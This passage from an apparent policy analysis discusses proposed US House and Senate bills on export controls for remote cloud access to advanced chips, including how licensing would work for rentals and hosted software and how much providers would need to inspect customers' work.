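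American cloud providers could lose some customers who have nothing to do with China. Latham & Watkins advises companies to plan for losing cloud access temporarily while a licence application is pending, and a German manufacturer might decide to keep its important work off American clouds as a result. The House bill gives such customers more reason to worry than the Senate's, because it covers every foreign person until BIS writes the exceptions. Senators seem to have had the problem in mind, since their bill would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress how planned rules would affect the competitiveness of the American cloud industry, and to report within a year on privacy, compliance costs and licensing delays.

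### Licensing a rental like a sale

The licensing system for purchased chips may not suit rented ones, even if both are equally dangerous. An exporter that ships 1,000 chips deals with one buyer and can wait for an answer. A cloud provider may open thousands of accounts in a day, and customers expect to add or release machines within minutes. If each change needed a licence, the service would stop being useful to them. BIS could avoid most of this problem by setting a threshold, as it did in November. A provider can hold up a transaction like the Shenzhen company's reservation of 125 servers for 90 days for a review.

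A broad definition is more of a problem for software. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* stresses that the House bill depends on the government finding that using an item could pose a serious risk. An online photo editor is unlikely to meet that test, and BIS would have little reason to try to control it. But a company that hosts chip-design or encryption software would have to wait for the regulations to learn whether it is covered, and a later administration could make a different finding. The Senate version is limited to listed items and infrastructure services, which gives such companies more certainty but would leave BIS unable to act if someone offered a dangerous listed program as a hosted application.

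A new statute would largely resolve the trade groups' complaint that cloud controls contradict BIS's earlier advice, because Congress can change the law that BIS was interpreting.

How much a provider would have to learn about its customers' work would depend on how BIS wrote the rule. A rule based on the customer's headquarters and the number of chips would require the provider to check ownership and count chips, but not to open the customer's files. A rule based on what the customer is making would be much more intrusive. To find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, the provider might have to examine the training data or test the model, and many customers would refuse to allow that. Encryption would make the inspection harder, and a dishonest customer could give the job a harmless name.

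The Senate's examples of risk all concern what the customer is making, so copying them into the licence requirement would push providers to inspect customers' work. BIS could instead use the examples to justify a finding about the chips, and then apply a simple test based on the customer's ownership and the size of the cluster. That would better protect customers' privacy, but a Chinese hospital would need a licence to use a large cluster, however harmless its work.
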